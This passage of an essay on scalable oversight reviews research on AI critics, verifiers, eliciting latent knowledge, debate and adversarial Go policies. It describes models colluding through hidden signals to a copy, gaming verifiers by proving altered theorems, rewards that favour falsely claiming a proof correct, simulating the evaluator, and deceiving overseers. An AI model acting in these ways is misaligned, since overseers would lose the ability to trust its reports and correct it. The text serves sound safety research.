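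These studies mostly used questions with short answers. Two models that share a false belief about Colombian law will agree on it, but a long argument gives a checker many more places to find an error. Later work on *QED* suggests that this matters. An and colleagues redesigned the checking so that one agent examined a proof's structure and citations and another went through its steps. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the mathematicians who had set the problems accepted all 17. A sample of 17 is small enough that the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 16%. Still, these were original research-level proofs, and a model with the prover's own weights picked out correct ones.

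### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

An assistant may register that something is wrong with an output and still not produce a critique that says what. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this. They asked how good an answer one gets by using different abilities of the same model to choose among its answers:

- Generator, *G*: the average quality of a single answer.
- Discriminator, *D*: the model writes *N* answers, and a discriminator, which scores whether an output is flawed without saying why, picks one. *D* is the average quality of the answer picked.
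- Critique, *C*: the model writes *N* answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw wins. *C* is the average quality of the winner.

*G*, *D* and *C* all measure answer quality, so they can be subtracted from one another. *D* − *G* reflects what the model can detect about its own answers, *C* − *G* reflects how far its critiques help a person choose, and *D* − *C* is the benefit of detection that the critiques don't convey to the person. Suppose single answers are right 60% of the time (*G*), the discriminator's picks 72% (*D*), and picks based on critiques 66% (*C*). The critiques then convey 6 of the available 12 percentage points, or half the benefit.

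With *N* = 2, *D* exceeded *C* for the models that wrote summaries, and the gap stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. Detection and explanation both improved, but explanation did not catch up. Showing people eight critiques of each answer raised *C*, though apparently not as far as *D*.

The artificial tasks gave mixed results. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true, and negative for addition, alphabetical sorting and a reading test. When the gap is negative, the model seems to explain flaws it cannot detect. This happens because someone checks each critique, and in the artificial tasks a program did so perfectly. The model can therefore suggest a flaw at low confidence and let the checker decide whether it is real, while the discriminator has to rely on its own score.

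A positive gap doesn't measure only hidden knowledge either. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws, in which case a critique would have no flaw to name. The model may also have knowledge that is hard to put into words, just as people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but cannot say how. The researchers list this among the limits of the whole approach, which doesn't help when the model cannot explain what is wrong with an output.

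This gap matters more once developers train on the assisted verdicts. If a model can write some excellent answers but cannot explain what is wrong with slightly worse ones, the judge has no grounds to score the worse ones lower. Training then favours whichever answers look best among those that nobody can fault.

Recent evidence suggests that models' answers don't use all of their knowledge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from fifteen open models on the same true and false claims. In their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, did better: both probes in a pair accepted only 9.1%. The probes had learned from labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from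 knowledge the models already had in usable form. A probe alone also doesn't help a human judge much, because it outputs a score without a reason.

### Training a critic on human verdicts

One response is to train models to explain better, but someone then has to judge which explanations are good. Judging critiques was no easier than judging answers on the task in the 2022 study, where labelers who compared two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers.

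Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, show both the difficulty and what one can do about it. Before special training, their proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws in them. To build the verifier, mathematicians had scored proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones, and the verifier had to list the problems in a proof and predict the score. Its reward depended on the score:

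1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

This rewards discrimination and neglects critique. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if every problem it lists is imaginary. So the team had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating of its analyses on fresh proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the true improvement may be smaller. The result still suggests that explanation can improve a good deal with no change in detection, as the expression premise requires.

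The team gradually replaced human verdicts with automatic labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked any that reported a problem. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no problems, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, all the labels were automatic, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model, which both writes and checks proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90.

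This is about as good a case as exists of an assistant keeping up with a policy that shares its weights. The model surpassed every contestant, and its checking improved along with its proofs. But the judges were professional mathematicians rather than contestants, and they could still read the proofs and the critiques. Their verdicts started the process and tested its results. The experiment does not establish that the automatic labels would stay accurate on proofs that those mathematicians could not follow or whose flaws they could not confirm.

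### What the assistant gains by reporting a flaw

Whether training encourages an assistant to be candid depends on what it rewards. If developers reward an assistant for every critique the judge accepts, it has an incentive to report real flaws, but also to invent convincing ones. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good output may be impossible to tell from a good critique of a poor one. If developers instead reward the policy and the assistant together whenever the judge approves the output, the assistant does best by reporting no flaws.

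Copies of the same model might also collude without exchanging messages. Because they share the same weights, the policy could put a phrase in its output that signals its copy to ignore a flaw, and a human reader would see nothing odd. A separate reward for valid critiques discourages this, since an assistant that leaves out a flaw loses the reward for reporting it, but this protection depends on how accurately the critiques are checked.

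Shao and colleagues' reward for self-assessment allows one to work out how good that check must be. Their model writes a proof and then scores it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for self-assessment, which is zero if the model and the verifier give opposite extreme scores. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw, which the verifier catches with probability *v* and otherwise misses entirely, and suppose the self-assessment loses no marks for other reasons. A model that reports the flaw earns, on average,

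0.24*v* + 0.76(1 − *v*),

and a model that claims the proof is perfect earns 1 − *v*. Reporting the flaw pays better only if *v* is more than one half. Changing the weights 0.76 and 0.24 does not move this threshold. For flaws that the verifier usually misses, the reward therefore favours a false claim of correctness, and those are the flaws for which a candid assistant would be most valuable.

A policy can also learn, or stumble on, what its assistant fails to check. An and colleagues found that models sometimes altered the problem, such as by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case, and then gave a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The system returned rejected proofs with the verifier's comments and asked for another attempt, so a proof of an altered problem could pass after attempts at the original had failed. An and colleagues now have a verifier compare the problem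 statements word by word, which closes this one loophole, but only after people had noticed it. Trębacz and colleagues also list gaming of checks and overreliance by developers among the risks of automated code review.

### More computation for the critic

One reply to these objections gives the critic more computation than the policy had. If a single attempt finds a given flaw with probability *r*, then *k* independent attempts find it at least once with probability

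1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A flaw that one attempt finds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of turning up at least once in 64 attempts. Shao and colleagues used 64 analyses per proof in their most intensive searches, and every problem that their model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64.

The formula also shows when extra computation doesn't help. If the model never notices a certain kind of flaw, *r* is zero and no number of attempts will find it. Suppose the model can't notice a tenth of all flaws and has a 5% chance of finding each of the others in a single attempt. Then 64 attempts will find 87% of all flaws, and more attempts can never find more than 90%. False alarms accumulate as well. If a critic reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of its analyses of sound proofs and analyzes each proof 64 times, it will raise at least one false alarm about nearly all of them.

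For this reason, some systems separate finding errors from judging them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes as many errors as possible and another classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. The design applies the critique claim to machines, since models that cannot locate an error can often correct it once they know where it is. The step-by-step checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected a flawed AI-written proof in nine of ten runs, but in three runs it failed to validate a sound one, often because it stalled on conventions that mathematicians leave unstated.

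### A different model as critic

Another reply gives up the shared weights. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from a different model family brought the largest gains, and that a verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. Gorbett and colleagues are much less optimistic. They start from an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

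*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second comes from shared blind spots. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some invented figures make the reason plain. Let the first model accept 20% of false claims, and vary the second:

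| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

A different critic helps if it is as good as the policy, but a moderate loss of accuracy cancels the benefit. Developers of the most capable policy in a field will have trouble finding an equally capable critic elsewhere, and a critic that is no better than the human judge may add nothing. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Lu and colleagues found the clearest advantage for a different critic when they compared it with a model that checks itself, while Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of different models within and across families. Gorbett and colleagues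 also had both models judge fixed claims, and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another wrote.

Shared errors are especially hard to detect because the models agree, and with a superhuman policy there may be no answer key to reveal them. Gorbett and colleagues partly address this by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. But the test can't distinguish two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right. More consistent models also produce fewer contradictions to find, whether or not they make fewer mistakes.

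### Assistants trained for oversight

A third possibility is to train an assistant specifically to oversee other models, which would give it knowledge that the policy's ordinary training does not supply. Schwettmann writes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the research organisation Transluce was founded partly on the idea that specialised agents, trained on vast amounts of safety-relevant data, could keep pace with the systems they oversee.

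*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), which Transluce published in July 2026, proposes training an assistant on a large collection of experiments on one "subject" model. The assistant would answer questions about how the subject behaves, such as whether it deliberately performs worse when it appears to be under test. It would first turn the question into a short program. For this example, the program generates twenty tasks, gives each to the subject with and without a label identifying it as a safety evaluation, has another model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. A person can then run the program and examine the results.

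Developers would therefore run many such programs and train the assistant to predict some of their outputs from the others, for example to find a type of task for which the gap exceeds 1.5. Running the program gives the right answer, so no human has to judge each example, and Steinhardt concludes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'". That would remove one of the main obstacles to training critics.

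The claim is correct about what the program outputs, but less so about what people want to know. In the example, a language model rates the replies. If the rater prefers a certain style, and the label changes the subject's style, the program will correctly output a gap even though the subject did not deliberately underperform. Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined question about oversight can be written as such a program. Even if this is true, someone has to judge whether a given program matches the intended question, which can also be difficult. The plan is also better suited to questions about a model's general behaviour than to whether a particular proof or economic programme is sound. And because the assistant's special knowledge comes from experiments on one subject, many of them would presumably have to be repeated for a new policy.

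Even a specialised assistant may fail when the policy trains against it. One reader of *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay in favour of such systems, objects that a policy whose general ability keeps growing could learn to deceive an overseer, even one that is superhuman at grading. Using the assistant only for audits would give the policy fewer chances to learn the assistant's weaknesses, but the same reader notes that developers would find an assistant less useful if they couldn't train with it. An audit may show that a policy's work is bad without providing a training signal to improve it.

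## The limit set by which flaws a human can verify

Suppose an assistant found every flaw in the policy's work, described each one as clearly as possible and never invented any. A human judge would still make mistakes, because they would have to decide whether each critique is true.

A verifiable flaw is one that the judge can confirm once someone has pointed it out. In the simplest kind of assisted evaluation, the judge rejects an output if they confirm a critique of it and accepts it otherwise. A perfect critic finds a critique the judge can confirm whenever one exists, so the judge rejects every output with a verifiable flaw. The critic can't get any other output rejected, because confirming a critique depends on the judge's abilities.

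A judge may be able to recognise far more flaws than they already know about. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to pass code that contains it, because the labelers pass it too. A model trained to write critiques that people find valid might still point it out, if people can verify it once they see it.

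### What a perfect critic leaves behind

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 70 are sound, 18 have flaws a human can verify, and 12 have only flaws a human can't verify. A judge with a perfect critic rejects the 18 and accepts the other 82, of which 12, or 14.6%, are flawed. That is about half the 30% that would be flawed if the judge accepted everything, but no critic could reduce it further. In the earlier formula for flaws among approved outputs, *d* is the share of flawed outputs that the assisted judge finds. In this example, *d* cannot exceed 18/30, or 60%.

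Training on these verdicts can make the accepted outputs worse. The policy gets no reward for outputs with verifiable flaws, but it gets as much for outputs with unverifiable flaws as for sound ones. If sound outputs are harder to produce, the policy may learn to produce more outputs with unverifiable flaws. Suppose these double from 12 to 24 for every 70 sound outputs. Then 24 of every 94 accepted outputs are flawed, or 25.5%.

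The judge's own records would show only progress. The judge rejected 18% of outputs before training and none afterwards. The measured flaw rate, meaning the share of accepted outputs in which the judge can confirm a flaw, is zero both times. The share of all the policy's outputs that are flawed has fallen a little from 30%. But users see only the outputs the judge accepts, and a larger share of those is now flawed.

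The doubling is an assumption. It means that about three quarters of the outputs that used to have verifiable flaws now have unverifiable ones, and the rest are now sound. If doing the work properly were the easiest way to avoid a verifiable flaw, all 18 of those outputs might become sound, and only 12% of accepted outputs would be flawed. Experiments that train a policy against a judge are needed to find out which of these happens.

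### The limit in complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues compare a human judge to a computer that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. They compare the model to a computer with no limit at all. If the judge checks critiques quickly in this sense, then "a confirmable critique of this output exists" is an NP statement, because the critique is itself the evidence. "No confirmable critique exists" is the opposite kind of statement, which belongs to the class coNP:

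for every critique *c* of reasonable length, *V*(*x*, *c*) = 0.

One critique is enough to show a judge that an output should fail, but nothing that short shows that it should pass. A judge who accepts an output is therefore relying on the critic to have searched thoroughly for flaws.

That condition applies to one fixed output, but training a policy means searching for an output that satisfies it. The problem is then whether there is an *x* such that, for every *c*, *V*(*x*, *c*) = 0. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂, which most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. In this analogy, a policy that imitates people can do only what people can do, unaided ratings extend supervision to NP and coNP, and one round of critiques extends it to Σ₂. Longer exchanges, in which models also criticise the critiques, extend it further.

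Even a judge who never errs cannot verify some flaws. If a policy wrongly claims that a long logical formula is false for all values of its variables, the critic can supply values that make it true, and the judge can check them. But if the policy wrongly claims that some values make a formula true, without giving them, the critic has to show that every combination fails. Complexity theorists generally believe that for some formulas there is no short proof of this. The judge can avoid the problem by rejecting any such claim that comes without the values, much as Leike and colleagues ask for explanations along with answers.

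Most importantly, the analogy leaves out human error. In the mathematics, any critique that *V* accepts is good by definition, but a person may dismiss a true critique or confirm a false one. A critic that invents objections can therefore get sound work rejected. Taking the majority result of many checks removes random errors, but not those caused by misconceptions the judges share.

In complexity theory, a check also counts as "quick" if it takes polynomial time, which can still mean a very large number of steps. If the steps grow with the square of a program's length, checking a million lines takes a trillion steps.

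Saunders and colleagues tried a simple version of the rule, in which an answer passes unless someone can write a critique that people would find helpful. They tested it on pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, using a model to predict how people would judge each critique. The rule picked out the honest summary more often when the model wrote more critiques, but it seemed to level off below the accuracy of a discriminator. A limit on which flaws people can verify would produce this pattern, but so would a model that prefers trivial complaints to serious ones, as they suspect theirs did.

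### Why a judge cannot confirm a flaw

A true critique can fail to convince an honest, careful judge for at least four reasons:

- Missing expertise: a specialist could confirm the flaw, but the judge is not one. Suppose a critique points out that a program reuses a secret random number when it signs messages, which lets an attacker calculate the signing key. A cryptographer would recognise the problem at once, but many programmers would have to take it on trust.
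- Length: the judge could check any single step of the critique, but there are too many steps. An objection to a railway timetable might depend on 40,000 combinations of delays.
- Unfamiliar concepts: the critique relies on ideas that no human has yet formed, such as a physical effect in computer chips that no physicist has described.
- Facts only the model knows: the judge understands the critique perfectly, but has no evidence that would show whether it is true.

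When a judge lacks expertise, an employer can find another who has it, until the policy surpasses every specialist. Better procedures seem most likely to help with length, because a judge may not need to check every step of an argument that models have broken into parts. The other two obstacles are harder to overcome, and the last can arise even when the disputed fact is simple.

### Facts that only the model knows

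*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. The system considers many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for people to follow, and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they would rate highly. The video shows the diamond on its pedestal if the actions keep thieves out, but also if they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

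To predict the video correctly when there is tampering, the model has to contain some information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report that information. A judge needs no expertise to understand the critique "that diamond is a fake", but can't confirm it, because the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is real.

One plan is to train the model to answer questions about cases that people can judge confidently, such as clumsy tampering by a weaker system, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different ways of answering would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the video. The two agree whenever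 people are right, and differ when tampering is good enough to fool people. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

An assistant trained to write critiques that a human judge confirms can succeed either by reporting all the flaws it detects or by reporting only those the judge would believe. Both kinds of assistant behave identically on flaws the judge can verify, so no test with the same judge can distinguish them.

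Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about this choice for an idealised model that has learned to give the highest-scoring answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every such model simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a model that gives the highest-scoring answers throughout training may still simulate the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in the training data as working or faulty. A model could learn from this either to recognise faulty programs or to predict the engineer's labels, and the difference would appear only with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

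The paper's title is stronger than its second theorem, which gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. The theorem also covers only training methods that don't favor one model over another when both perform equally well. A method that gave feedback on a model's internal activity might fall outside the theorem, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction. Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, abandoning a method once they can describe a single plausible scenario in which it fails. They think a model trained on easy questions might well answer the hard ones honestly. Together, the arguments establish that good answers during training do not guarantee honesty, but they do not establish how often dishonesty would result.

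Better instruments can make some hidden facts visible. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. More cameras in the SmartVault would expose some tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a more capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. Access to the model's own data may not be enough either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator every point it measures with a laser. The operator cannot interpret the points, but the drone's system can use them to estimate the shapes of objects.

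### Teaching the judge

*V* can change because people can learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. If similar lessons let the judge in the invented example confirm the flaws in 6 of the 12 unverifiable outputs, the share of accepted outputs that are flawed would fall from 14.6% to 7.9%.

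Professional Go players may have learned from machines on a larger scale. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another. This "tension" is high when players leave many connected fights unresolved. It was fairly stable until 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo had beaten a top professional, and has stayed above its old level since. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it, although Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with earlier advances in Go programs. People's error rates still climb as fights accumulate, while those of Go programs seem to stay low.

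These examples are favourable to teaching because the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and already shared a board, pieces and rules with AlphaZero. Christiano and colleagues consider cases without this common ground. A model's most accurate account of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Even a willing teacher would then have trouble explaining what is wrong in terms the judge knows.

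They also doubt that teaching would be fast enough. Even if AI assistants explained everything honestly and as well as they could, producing explanations might take far more computation than training a model that only makes good predictions. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor could well take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This is a guess, and it may prove wrong in many fields. Where it is right, developers would have to hold the policy back until the judges catch up, or accept work that the judges do not yet understand.

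### Ruling out wrong answers

A judge may need less knowledge to refute an answer than to confirm one. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure the illness is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right on questions that no single expert can answer.

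Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. A "no" rules out one option. Let *w* be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoids the ruled-out option, and *a* the share that it answers correctly. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer coincides with it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Therefore 1 − *w* = (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1), which gives

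*a* = (*K* − 1)*w* − (*K* − 2).

If each question has four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, it is right 70% of the time, and nobody has to supply a correct answer to calculate this.

Because each "no" carries less information than a correct answer, an evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. That is about 4 times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with sixteen options. Specialists' mistakes also affect the estimate more when there are many options. With sixteen, an error of one percentage point in *w* changes the estimate of *a* by fifteen points.

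Yin and colleagues had a model sort abstracts of medical papers by type of disease, and estimated its accuracy at 68.8% using ruled-out options and 70.4% using ordinary labels. They also used the method to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the researchers generated the "no" answers from the known correct ones instead of asking specialists, so the experiments test the statistics and not whether specialists can reliably rule options out.

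The method helps when the necessary expertise is spread over several people. It assumes that the specialist in the right field would recognise the answer, so a panel of all *K* specialists could settle any question. The correction for undetected errors works only because every wrong answer has a known chance of coinciding with the ruled-out option. If no specialist can recognise a kind of error, that chance is zero, and the formula counts the error as a success. A judge also can't use an accurate estimate of *a* to identify which of the remaining answers are wrong.

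### Showing a flaw by its effect

A critic may not need to convince the judge by argument if it can make the flaw cause a visible failure, as in Christiano's example of breaking into vulnerable software. The clearest experiments with a superhuman system come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

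The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A critic that merely said the ring was in danger would have been contradicting a far stronger player, but once the game is over, anyone who knows the rules can see whether the critic was right.

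People could also understand this flaw once they had seen it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019 and could have verified the weakness at any time, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before a trained adversary found it.

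Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. Each program defended well against the attacks it had trained on, or at least played at a professional level, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

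| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on example positions | A different trick, which induces the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
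| A different type of neural network | A ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program searched eight times as many steps. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it attacked. People find the variations on the ring minor and no harder to defend against than the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is fairly easy to defend against any fixed attack, and much harder to defend against an opponent who can look for another.

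In Go, a judge who cannot evaluate a single move can still confirm a flaw in a superhuman policy by watching the policy lose. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that no flaw exists, since KataGo defeated its original adversary and then lost to a retrained one. This method also depends on failures that are quick, harmless and visible. A lost game does no harm, but no government would carry out an economic programme just to test a critic's objection. In the SmartVault example, even carrying out the plan might not reveal the flaw, because the camera would still show a diamond even if the diamond were gone.

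## Breaking a hard-to-see flaw into steps a human can check

A judge who cannot confirm a critique directly may be able to confirm it after a series of narrower challenges. Suppose a policy writes a 4,096-line proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, and the assistant objects that the proof has a gap. Given the definitions, the judge could check almost any single line, but not thousands of them. So the judge asks the policy to state exactly what it has established by line 2,048. The proof is sound only if the first half establishes that statement and the second half derives the theorem from it. Any gap must be in one of the halves, and the assistant has to say which.

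The assistant picks the second half. The policy states what it has established by line 3,072, the assistant picks again, and the part in dispute shrinks to 1,024 lines, then 512. After twelve challenges, one line remains. There, the policy infers that a certain function has a largest value on an interval because the function is continuous there, but the interval leaves out its endpoints. The judge does not understand the proof's subject but can confirm that this doesn't follow by thinking of the numbers between 0 and 1, excluding 0 and 1, since none of them is the largest.

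If the proof is sound and the objection false, the dispute ends at a correct line whichever halves the assistant picks, and the judge dismisses the objection. This works because the assistant commits itself at every stage. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The critic names a particular lemma as the *first* mistake, so it can't later attack the earlier results on which the lemma relies. The dispute ends with an inference about "free functors", and a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows from three premises that both sides accept. Irving et al. expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because it is unclear how well people check statements whose words they don't understand.

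Narrowing a dispute can help when a critique is long, and sometimes when the judge lacks expertise. It doesn't help when only the policy can observe the relevant facts, such as whether the SmartVault's diamond is real. Irving and colleagues note that two sides cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

### Debate between players without limits

In debate, the general form of this procedure, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors. In the 2018 proposal, both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that said the most useful true things as the winner, and the other loses. For example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that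 an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover things like beaches and weather, but the judge sees only this one exchange. If both systems made their strongest argument at every turn, the outcome of the exchange is evidence about the whole comparison, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as a question for experiment, but they prove what would follow from perfect play. With a polynomial-time judge, one round of critiques reaches Σ₂, and further replies lengthen the formula to

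∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge. In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has an answer, and so on until the judge says yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

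Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle disputes about claims far beyond what it could check alone. There are 25 primes below 100. A debater who claims there are 26 must also say how many are below 50. If it gives the true number, 15, it is committed to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, and its opponent picks that half. After about seven rounds, it has to defend the claim that a single number, say 91, is prime, and the judge can divide 91 by 7. For the primes below a trillion, the same dispute takes about forty rounds, and the judge still only adds, subtracts and tests one number.

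But the opponent must know which half contains the false count. Anyone can work this out for numbers below 100, but no computer could do the counting for numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem does not account for this problem because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Debates between people soon showed that the limit matters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe several tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules introduced to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and settle its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the debate had gone since and so could not adjust its story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this rule, called cross-examination,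 also expands the set of problems that debate can in theory settle, from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

The researchers found no debate rule that prevented the strategy that had succeeded in the physics debates, which they call an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has many steps, and both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can tell which few steps are faulty.

In the 4,096-line proof, the assistant knew where the gap was. If it knew only that the theorem was false, it would have to guess at each challenge, and its twelve guesses would lead to the faulty line only once in 4,096 attempts on average. On every other attempt, the judge would see a correct line and side with the policy. An assistant could check all 4,096 lines, but the steps of many arguments break into further steps when someone questions them. After forty halvings, there are about a trillion possible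 endpoints, most of which nobody has written down.

For example, efficient tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into two ranges, and asserts that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that one assertion is false, but it would have to factor the number to tell which one every time, and factoring may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work for long, since the honest debater could explain that divisors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little.

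Their physics examples had no such telltale feature. A debater with a false answer builds a misleading argument by repeatedly picking supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, ten such claims, if independent, have less than a one in a thousand chance of all being true, yet the debater need not know which are false. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. Two of them already had around thirty steps with less than half filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side.

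The problem is likely to get worse with a superhuman policy. An expert's reason for a belief often depends on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, so it can be very different from any argument the layperson could follow. Similarly, a policy could use its own concepts to detect that a conclusion is false, but be unable to find the error in a long argument for it in human terms. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on such arguments only when a random search would turn up a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Later theorists have worked on both cases.

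### Writing out every step

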